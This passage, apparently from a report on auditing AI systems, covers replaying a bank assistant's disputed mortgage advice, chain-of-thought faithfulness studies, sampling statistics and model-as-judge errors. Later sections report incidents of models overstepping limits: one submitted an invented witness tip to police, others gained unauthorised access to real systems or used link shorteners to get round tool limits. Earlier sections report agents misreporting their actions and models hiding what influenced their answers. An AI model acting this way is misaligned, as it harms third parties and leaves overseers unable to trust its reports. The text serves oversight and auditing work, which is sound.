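*BlockLock* (2026) instead leaves the routines alone and fixes the size and shape of the batch in the runs being compared. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, checks it, and rolls back where it differs from the reference result. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the routines alone aren't enough, because the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations also affects what the routines receive. Few commercial services seem to offer any of this. In January, *LLM-42* described deterministic generation as largely confined to debugging and verification. One reason it gives is that, with the earlier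 remedy, a single request that needs deterministic output can slow the whole batch, by 56% in one test.

### When exact replay is possible

To reproduce an answer word for word, the bank needs the same model files, software build, chip type, division of work between chips and random seed, along with saved responses from every tool. The system must also have been running in a deterministic mode when it produced the original answer. If the bank turns that mode on in September, its replays from then on will match one another, but they may not match an answer that an ordinary server produced in March.

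| Situation | What the bank can compare |
|---|---|
| Own copy of the model, deterministic mode already on in March, everything recorded | The exact text |
| Own copy of the model and the seed, but ordinary server settings or different chips | The recorded answer, token by token, with a few mismatches |
| Rented closed model, same version still on offer | How often each kind of answer occurs |
| Version retired | Only how a different model behaves |

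For the second row, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the recorded prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model instead of generating the answer again. They then work out which token the recorded seed would have selected at each position. This way, one early mismatch can't throw off the rest of the comparison. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and about 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a correctly run model and one compressed to 4-bit precision. They expect statistical checks like this to remain necessary wherever providers use a mixture of chips and software.

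An auditor can't reconstruct a disputed answer from a closed model unless the provider helps. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that auditors send ordinary-looking requests and require the provider to prove how closely the responses follow the model it claims to run, without requiring a bit-for-bit match. These proofs reveal systematic cheating across many requests, so they wouldn't settle what happened to one. *From Models to Services* (2026) says that without the provider's cooperation, statistical tests of a closed model can only compare the service with its own earlier samples.

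The bank rents its model and has no seed, so the third row applies. The bank can estimate how often the March configuration produces the disputed recommendation, but only if the provider still offers the same version and has not changed it without notice.

### What to hold fixed and what to compare

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for this kind of test. In a live rerun, the assistant calls its tools again, so a different answer may come from changed data. A controlled replay avoids this because the tester supplies the environment as it was. For the mortgage case, that means the March index, prompts and guardrails, the stored note as it read then, and the old calculator. The bank also has to stop the replays from writing to the customer's live memory and reset any stored state between runs.

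A replay needs more than the recorded tool responses, because the assistant may make a request it didn't make on 3 March, such as a calculation for a repayment mortgage. The bank can handle that request by running the old version of the calculator, which can compute any loan. But if the assistant requests an income check, nobody knows what the outside company would have replied in March, so the bank has to decide in advance whether to stop the run or supply an assumed figure.

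Khatchadourian also shows that how consistent an AI agent appears depends on whether one compares its decisions or its tool calls. The study analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two sets of invented financial tasks. On tasks with faulty data, one model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one of these cases, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. In three cases, another model made the same sequence of tool calls in every run but reached different decisions.

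The study consistently recorded which tools the agents called, but not the inputs, so two runs with identical paths might have looked up different customers. When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's text, it filled in a default, so some of the agreement may be artificial. The chance that all runs agree also falls as the number of runs rises. If an agent gives its usual answer nine times in ten, and each run is independent, three runs will all match 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%. A supplier's claim that its agent "gives consistent results" means little without the number of runs and the level at which they were compared.

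### One hundred replays with and without the rate sheet

The reviewer runs the recorded input 100 times under configuration 43, from the first draft to the delivered answer. The assistant recommends the interest-only mortgage in 62 of the runs. The reviewer then removes the outdated rate sheet from the retrieved passages, changes nothing else, and runs the input another 100 times. The assistant recommends the mortgage in 8 of these runs. A colleague sorts the answers without knowing which runs included the rate sheet, so that nobody's theory affects the count.

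The difference and its margin of error are:

0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.11

Having the sheet in the prompt raised the rate of bad recommendations by 54 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 43 to 65. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the provider didn't change the model partway through. Mixing runs with and without the sheet, instead of doing one batch after the other, guards against a model change skewing the comparison.

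This is strong evidence about the system's tendency, but it cannot prove what caused the answer of 3 March. Even with the sheet in place, 38 runs in 100 went well, and 8 went wrong without it, so the original answer could have gone wrong without the sheet too.

The reviewer can, however, limit that doubt by treating each run as one draw of the system's random behaviour. Adding the sheet raises the number of bad draws from 8 in 100 to 62. Even if all 8 are among the 62, the other 54 went wrong only with the sheet present. So at least 54/62, or 87%, of bad answers under the March conditions would not have been bad without the sheet. Sampling error could lower that limit to about 75%. This is a probability for answers of this kind, and it applies to the disputed answer only to the extent that the September replays match what ran in March.

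If none of the 100 replays had produced the recommendation, the reviewer should have suspected that the record lacked an input or that the model had changed. But the model's true rate of producing the recommendation could still have been as high as about 3%, so the original might have been a rare output.

### Testing other explanations

A large effect from one input doesn't rule out others. The reviewer therefore changes other things one at a time, with 100 runs each.

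| Replay | Bad recommendations in 100 | Reduction from 62, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded input, repeated at the end | 59 | 3 ± 14 |
| Rate sheet removed | 8 | 54 ± 11 |
| Rate sheet replaced with the one issued on 2 March | 44 | 18 ± 14 |
| Search widened to include repayment mortgages | 17 | 45 ± 12 |
| Stored note about a second property removed | 21 | 41 ± 12 |
| Suitability pass mark restored to 0.80 | 57 | 5 ± 14 |

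The first row is a control. A rate close to the original 62 gives no sign that the model changed during the test.

Removing the sheet took away an old rate, but also the only interest-only rate the assistant had. The third row separates these effects by replacing the old sheet with the current one, and the assistant still recommends the loan 44 times. So the sheet's age explains only part of its effect, and loading new sheets on time would leave most of the problem in place. Widening the search helps more, presumably because the assistant can then compare the interest-only loan with something else.

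The reductions add up to far more than 62 points because they overlap. If a bad recommendation needs both a cheap rate and an apparent repayment plan, removing either one prevents it, so it counts toward both reductions. It would therefore be wrong to report that the sheet was "54% responsible".

The result is inconclusive for the pass mark, which the unapproved edit of 1 March lowered. The change might have had no effect or might have added nearly 20 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 740 runs of each kind. A saved score for the second draft might have settled the question for this answer without any replay.

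### The assistant's own explanation

The customer may ask why nobody asks the assistant for its reasons. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the bank may have saved it. In the saved text for 3 March, the assistant might have written that the customer wanted the lowest payment and would repay the loan from the sale of a second property. Asking the assistant again in September would be less reliable than reading that text, because it would compose a new explanation from whatever the reviewer gave it.

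Ren and colleagues treat stated reasoning as "a claim to test". The part about what an agent did is easy to test. Vispute and Kadam propose intercepting the agent's tool calls independently and comparing them with its account. In their example, an agent reports a search in Montreal when the call specified another region. This comparison catches false accounts of an agent's actions, but it can't verify the reasons for them.

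To test a model's stated reasons, researchers usually add a hint to the prompt, find the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that the user favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites earlier figures of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 11.8% of influenced cases contained no acknowledgement in either place. These rates depend on the method of counting, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results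 almost 13 percentage points apart.

In the mortgage case, the suspect input came from a search rather than from the customer, which appears to make disclosure less likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or as the same text returned by a tool. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write down the decision to follow it if the preference had come from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The two sources also differed in how often answers followed a preference without saying so. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this second gap on seven models and widened it on four. The experiment used opinions rather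 than interest rates, and another model judged the texts, but a second judge from a different company found the same pattern.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared two ways of influencing seven models. In one, the user told the model to act on a detail and hide that it had done so. In the other, the detail came up in a passing remark, such as one that an airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. A second model, told exactly which detail to look for, read the reasoning. When the user had demanded secrecy, it detected 60% to 94% of the answers that the detail had changed. For passing remarks, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth.

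In one kind of task, instructions like those a developer might add to reduce bias cut detection of passing remarks from 16% to 5%. The remarks still influenced the choices, so the reasoning looked cleaner than it was. This result should worry a bank that tries to keep its assistant on topic.

However, there is good evidence that explanations can contain real information about how a model decides. In Duzan and Stickland's experiment, even models told to conceal an influence usually revealed it. They also cite earlier work in which reading models' reasoning caught more cheating on tests than watching their actions alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped someone else predict what the model would do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable*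 (2026) cautions that explanations, like answers, can change from one run to the next, so a single explanation isn't definitive.

These results are compatible. Reasoning text is useful for finding possible causes of an answer but unreliable for ruling them out. In the mortgage case, the saved text mentions the second property, and the replays support that as a cause, since removing the note cut bad recommendations by 41 points. The text doesn't mention the rate sheet, even though removing it had a larger effect. A reviewer who trusted the explanation would have corrected the note but not the rate sheet or the narrow search.

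### From a claim back to its evidence

A long run may contain hundreds of steps, too many to remove one at a time. The reviewer can find the ones worth testing by starting from the answer's claims and working backwards.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that maps the evidence behind an agent's claims. The tool runs beside the agent, and ordinary software uses fixed rules to copy the agent's messages, tool calls and results into trace records. A second AI agent then groups related records into units of evidence and groups those units into phases of work. It also links items to show whether one frames, uses, produces, informs, checks or supports another. A reviewer can click on a claim, follow its links to the files and actions behind it, and open the original records.

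In one of the two examples, a coding agent added a route-finding function to a software library. The agent's final message reported a single passing test run. The map showed that the first version had passed its tests, and that the agent then found a problem with missing points, patched the function and tested the patch separately. The reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

An auditor using this method on the mortgage answer would trace "£820 a month" to the calculator's result, then to the 4.1% rate, and finally to an out-of-date sheet. They would trace the claim about repayment to the stored note, then to what the customer had typed in January.

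The second AI agent is the weak point because its groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong. Kim and colleagues call the map an aid to auditing and keep the underlying records visible so that reviewers can check it. They haven't yet measured whether the map makes reviewers faster or more accurate, or whether the same session yields the same map twice.

Even a good map shows only what was connected, not what would have happened under other conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that a log can establish which documents an agent used, but that showing what an answer depended on generally requires replaying the run, removing an input, deliberately introducing faults or tracking how data flowed. They treat a dependence inferred from the model's stated reasons as merely declared by the agent.

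Automated diagnosis is not yet a substitute. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs cited by Ren and colleagues, the best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Wang and colleagues list dedicated tools built since then, including AgenTracer and Aegis, but class any such attribution as an inference, because a log never shows that the result would have been different without a given step. A bank can reasonably use these tools to list steps to replay, but 14% accuracy is too low for deciding whom to blame.

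Sometimes the reviewer can locate the failing step by correcting each step in turn, starting with the earliest. Here the first step to check is the summary of 12 January. The reviewer changes the note to "Customer might sell a second property", which is what the customer said, and replays the March answer. If the bad recommendations fall about as much as they did when the note was missing, the fault is mainly that the summary presented a possibility as certain. If they barely fall, the assistant is treating possibilities as plans, and the bank has to repair that as well.

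### Writing the finding

The finding should keep apart the parts that rest on different kinds of evidence. For this complaint, it might state the following:

- On 3 March the assistant recommended an interest-only mortgage without an income check, using a rate sheet that the bank had replaced the day before, under a configuration that nobody had approved. The bank's records establish this, and the outside company's log confirms the missing check.
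- A named adviser judged the recommendation unsuitable, for reasons given in writing.
- In September, replays of the recorded input gave the same recommendation 62 times in 100. Removing the rate sheet, widening the search or removing the stored note each reduced this substantially.
- The replays do not prove which of these caused the original answer. The bank used the model version named in its records, but has only the provider's word that it is the same model.
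- Because the bank did not save the second draft's score, the effect of the lowered pass mark remains undecided.

The reviewer attaches the record identifiers, the rule for sorting the answers, and all 700 replays with their settings, so that somebody else can repeat the work. Without the replays that found nothing, a reader couldn't tell whether the reviewer had tested only six explanations, or had tested sixty and reported only the ones that worked.

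The bank can act on the finding without resolving the remaining doubt about 3 March. It can widen the search, correct the stored note and restore the income check. It can also search its decision records for every other customer whose answer drew on the old rate sheet from 2 March until someone replaced it in April.

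## Judging behaviour across many answers

The bank can search for every answer that used the old rate sheet because it has already investigated one of them. That search won't find unsuitable advice with a different cause. The replays don't help much either, because they measured only how often the assistant mishandles one customer's question. To judge whether the assistant behaves acceptably, the bank needs to know roughly what share of its 200,000 monthly answers are unacceptable, and who receives them.

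The dashboard counts an unsuitable recommendation in fluent English as a success. Complaints miss most such faults too, because customers complain only about the ones they can see. A customer may not notice the fault in an interest-only loan for decades. An employee who receives salary data they had no right to, as in ISACA's example, has no reason to complain. Suppose 1,000 of March's answers were unacceptable and 20 of those led to complaints. A manager who relied on complaints would put the rate of unacceptable answers at 0.01%, when it was 0.5%.

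A program can test every record against structural policies, such as requiring an income check, so the bank needs a sample only for rules that take judgement, such as suitability. An answer violates one of these rules if a qualified adviser, applying the bank's written standard, would call it unacceptable.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an adviser reads 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no violation. If a share p of all answers are violations, the chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

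(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 answers, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would be clean.

| Answers reviewed, all clean | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations that 200,000 answers could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

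The same formula gives the sample needed to find a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 answers, the bank has to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. About 28,000 is enough for a single month, because the sample is then a sizeable part of that month's answers. Reading 30,000 answers at five minutes each takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Some faults are rarer still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's published tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company's own monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. At 0.0002%, or one in 500,000, a reviewer would need to check about 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

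These bounds assume that the adviser recognises every violation and that the answers are independent. An adviser who notices only 80% of violations can claim a bound of 1.25% from 300 clean answers. Three hundred answers from 60 conversations contain less information than 300 from separate ones, because a false note in memory can affect every answer in a conversation. The violation rate also depends on the denominator. If only one answer in ten recommends a product, a rate of 0.5% across all answers could mean a rate of 5% among recommendations.

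Sampling also determines how long a fault goes unnoticed. If the bank reads 300 of its 200,000 answers each month, any given violation has a 0.15% chance of being in the sample. On average, about 670 violations will occur before the adviser reads one, whether the fault is common or rare, but a common fault reaches that number sooner. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers takes a little over three months.

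### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the bank can estimate the overall rate directly from the sample. But the sample will contain few answers from small groups. In March, 4,000 of the assistant's requests timed out at the suitability check or took the fallback that skips it. A random sample of 1,000 answers would include about 20 answers to those requests.

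A stratified sample fixes the number of answers from each group. The next table uses the March groups and invented review results.

| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed the first draft | 192,000 | 400 | 1 | 480 |
| Check blocked the first draft | 4,000 | 300 | 6 | 80 |
| Check gave no result | 4,000 | 300 | 33 | 440 |
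| All | 200,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |

Each estimate is the group's violation rate multiplied by the number of answers in the group. The estimates add up to 1,000 violations in 200,000 answers, an overall rate of 0.5%. Dividing the 40 violations found by the 1,000 answers read would give 4%, which is eight times too high because the bank deliberately read a larger share of the risky answers.

The bank learns that unchecked answers go wrong far more often, at 11%, and account for nearly half the violations. It knows much less about ordinary answers, because its estimate of 480 violations among them is based on only one found, and the 95% interval runs from about a dozen to 2,700. A bank that wants a firm overall rate would need to read more ordinary answers, even though most of them will be fine. More than a quarter of the unchecked requests also have no records to review, which can bias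 the result.

In a risk-targeted sample, the reviewer picks answers where violations seem likely, such as interest-only recommendations to older customers, or drafts that somebody released even though a guardrail had flagged them. This is usually the fastest way to find faults, and a single fault can disprove a claim about all answers. But 30 violations in 100 targeted answers give no estimate of the overall rate, and a targeted sample with no violations is reassuring only if the reviewer judged the risks correctly. The bank also needs some random reviews every month to find faults that nobody thought of.

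### Review by another model

Since people can't read 200,000 answers a month, many organisations have a second model judge them. Two measures describe how well it does this: sensitivity, the share of real violations it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable answers it does not flag.

Suppose 0.5% of the answers are violations, and the reviewing model has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

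| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 3,980 | 195,020 | 199,000 |
| All | 4,880 | 195,120 | 200,000 |

Only 900 of the 4,880 flagged answers, or 18%, are real violations. The model wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, but acceptable answers outnumber violations 199 to 1. Reporting the flagged rate as the violation rate would give 2.44% instead of 0.5%.

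The bank can work back to the true rate, because the flagged answers are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.005

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It needs accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from human labels. The bank draws a random set of answers and has two advisers label each one separately under the written standard. After the advisers settle their disagreements, the bank compares the model's verdicts with theirs. Whoever writes the model's instructions should not see these answers beforehand, or they may tune the instructions to fit them.

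When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity greatly changes the corrected rate. If the bank assumed a specificity of 98.5% when it was really 98%, the formula would give a violation rate of 1.06%, about double the right figure. If it assumed 97.5%, the result would be slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human labels, and even then the corrected rate has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points. If the bank had instead used human labels to count violations in 3,000 randomly chosen answers, without the model, the margin would have been about 0.25 points.

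The model is more useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose the advisers spend their 3,000 reviews on 500 randomly chosen flagged answers and 2,500 unflagged ones. They would expect to find about 92 violations among the flagged answers and one among the unflagged. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives an estimate near 1,000 violations, with a margin of roughly 240 either way. A simple random sample of 3,000 answers would leave a margin of about 500. This method doesn't require separate values for the model's sensitivity and specificity, and because people also read unflagged answers, it can reveal violations that the model misses.

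Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure. A random set of 3,000 answers contains only about 15 violations. If the model catches 14 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%. The bank can add violations from past complaints, but those are probably the obvious ones, so they will make the model look more sensitive than it is.

### Errors that model reviewers share

Researchers have repeatedly found that models used as judges favour longer answers and text that resembles their own. When comparing two answers, they can favour whichever comes first. These biases are a problem for the bank because the violations it most needs to find are long and well written. A reviewer built on the same model as the assistant may also accept the reasoning that led to the assistant's mistake.

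Sensitivity also depends on the kind of violation. In Duzan and Stickland's study, the model that read other models' reasoning often missed the influence of passing remarks. Suppose the bank measured 90% sensitivity on blatant violations, but the real ones are subtle and the model catches only 45% of them. The corrected estimate would then be 0.24%, about half the true rate, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

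Adding more models helps if they make different mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration has awarded a contract to develop a "jury" of models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports across one million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The announcement gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of demand for such juries than of how well they work. A majority vote also doesn't remove mistakes that the models share, and Rhodes's four models shared mistakes when sorting an agent's rules.

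Model reviewers might also misreport deliberately. Anthropic has published case studies of agents acting against their instructions, including by mislabelling a transcript. The bank can test for both accidental and deliberate misses by adding unmarked known violations to the review queue each month and counting how many the reviewers flag.

### Paired tests, repeated tests and drift

Live records contain what real customers asked and received, but they are poor evidence about causes. If customers with foreign-sounding names receive more interest-only recommendations, the reason may be their names, their incomes or the products they ask about. A controlled test can separate these possible causes.

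In a paired test, the bank sends the assistant two invented applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as the customer's name. Suppose it runs 500 pairs, each with one name common in ethnic group A and one common in ethnic group B, and records whether each customer gets an interest-only recommendation. The assistant treats both customers alike in 430 pairs. In 47 pairs only the customer from group A gets the recommendation, and in 23 only the customer from group B does. If names made no difference, the 70 unequal pairs should split about 35 to 35, and a split at least as uneven as 47 to 23 would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The gap between the two groups' recommendation rates is (47 − 23) / 500, or 4.8 percentage points.

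Names may not have changed the outcome in all 70 unequal pairs, because answers vary between runs and some pairs would differ even with identical names. The bank can estimate how many by running a batch of identical pairs. The test also covers only the attribute the bank chose to vary. Customers also reveal their background through spelling, addresses and what they ask, and an assistant that ignores names may still respond to those.

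A repeated test set is a fixed collection of questions that the bank runs after each change to the model, instructions, index or guardrails. The disputed question from March belongs in it. One run of each question isn't enough. If a question goes wrong one time in ten, 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing the fault, compared with 10% for a single run. Because the bank fills the set with difficult cases, its failure rate isn't an estimate of the rate among customers. Developers learn to pass a set they see every week, so the bank should keep some questions hidden from them.

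Drift checks look for changes in live behaviour between tests. Suppose the assistant makes 20,000 recommendations a month, and the share for interest-only mortgages rises from 12% to 15%. Random variation would account for about half a point, so something has changed. The assistant may be behaving differently, or interest rates may have risen and led more customers to ask for low payments. The bank can use a drift check to decide when to investigate, but the check seldom identifies what is wrong.

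The reviewing model can drift too. If an update lowers its specificity from 98% to 97%, monthly flags rise from 4,880 to 6,870 even though the assistant hasn't changed. Running the reviewer on the same labelled answers after each update would show the drop.

Good test results before release don't establish how the assistant will behave in use. It could pass all of 10,000 tests and still have a fault in 0.03% of answers, or 60 a month. More importantly, the tests cover only situations that somebody imagined. In the mortgage case, the stored note, the outdated rate sheet and the lowered pass mark all came after the bank had approved configuration 41.

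### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was about the killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

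This run went well by operational measures, since the model found a page, devised a task and completed it without a technical fault. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A program checking the log for logins and purchases would have passed the run, because recognising the violation required judging whether an invented witness statement is destructive.

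Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they hadn't noticed the tip either. A record held by the recipient helps only if someone there reads it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered police records but that the notification email went to spam.

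The discovery came from a review of old transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and expanded in stages. In these tests, Anthropic asks a model to attack a practice system that is supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent's help. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, also from tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR.

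The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That result is reassuring, though less so than it first appears. Claude could review only what the initial scan passed on, so if each stage independently caught 90% of incidents, the two together would catch 81%. Finding all four known incidents again is also a small test of sensitivity, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, all coming from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be less sensitive to other kinds of incidents.

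The false tip came to light after Anthropic started looking for something milder. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, recounts that the company looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins, and only afterwards for less severe cases in which a model used real websites in unintended ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the results into four categories:

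- using a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

All of this depended on the transcripts. Anthropic had kept the model's instructions and the text it submitted, so the company could establish which prohibitions applied. It could also establish that the tip was invented, because the website gave no description of a perpetrator. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 14 days, as LangSmith does by default, the evidence would have been gone by 1 August. Investigating the January incident required records more than six months old.

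The records are evidence that these actions happened, but outsiders can't tell how often. As Rijo points out, the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic also searched the most likely places first, so even a count of incidents would not have given a rate for Claude's work in general. Anthropic could have provided that rate by also reviewing a random sample and publishing the results.

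Anthropic had already begun stopping some actions as they happen, which would cut the delay far more than faster reviews of old transcripts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip, because that model was using websites as its task required.

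After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that the company moved some tests offline and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. New tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tried them. This test was necessary but easy, because the company already knew the cases. A better test would use unintended actions that the tools' developers hadn't seen.

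### What Utah's prescription reviews could detect

The same arithmetic applies at a smaller scale to a Utah company's plan for supervising an AI that prescribes acne treatment. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Patients upload photographs of their faces, and the AI chooses a topical treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage will cover about 500 more patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to about 600.

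| What the physicians have reviewed, with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of having seen an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3% | 10% |
| First 500 patients | 0.6% | 39% |
| First 600 patients | 0.5% | 45% |

The plan could therefore reveal a common fault early. If the AI mishandled one patient in 20, the first 100 would almost certainly include a case, and the physician would stop the error before the prescription went out. But a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000 would probably go unseen through the first two stages. From the second stage on, review can no longer prevent an error, only shorten the time until somebody corrects it.

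A weekly sample's ability to detect errors depends on its size and on how the company draws it. Suppose the physician checks 20 random prescriptions a week and an update introduces an error that affects 2% of patients. The physician has a one in three chance of seeing the error in any given week, and would need seven or eight weeks to have a 95% chance. If the sample stays the same size as the service grows, more errors occur before the physician sees one. At 200 prescriptions a week, 20 reviews cover 10% of them, and on average ten errors occur before the physician sees one. At 2,000 prescriptions a week, the average rises to 100 errors.

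Another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, avoids this by sampling a percentage. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the early stages differently, as 250 patients reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting by drug class is the better design, because a fault confined to a rarely prescribed drug might not appear among the first 250 patients.

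The acne plan has limits besides sample size. A physician who sees the same photographs as the AI can't see an allergy the patient forgot to mention. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree too readily, which the company could measure by having some of them prescribe without seeing the AI's choice. Some harms appear only after weeks of treatment, so a check on the day of the prescription would miss them. The weekly follow-ups KSL describes may detect more of these harms than the physicians' reviews, provided that patients who stop responding don't count as successes.

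Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. If none of them had contained an error, the upper bound on the error rate for similar cases would be about 0.03%, far lower than 500 live patients can establish. But that bound would apply only to patients like those in the tests, with photographs of similar quality. The first live patients can show whether actual patients and their photographs match the test cases, so they are useful despite their small number.

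The state receives monthly reports on matters such as the number of patients and any outcomes observed. A report of 400 patients and no known harm would not show whether anyone had looked for harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also lets the company pass data, with patients' identities removed, to outside auditors vetted by the state for "statistical validation". To do this well, the auditors, like the bank's auditor, would need a full list to sample from. They would also need every case in which a physician changed the AI's choice, and the version of the AI that made that choice.
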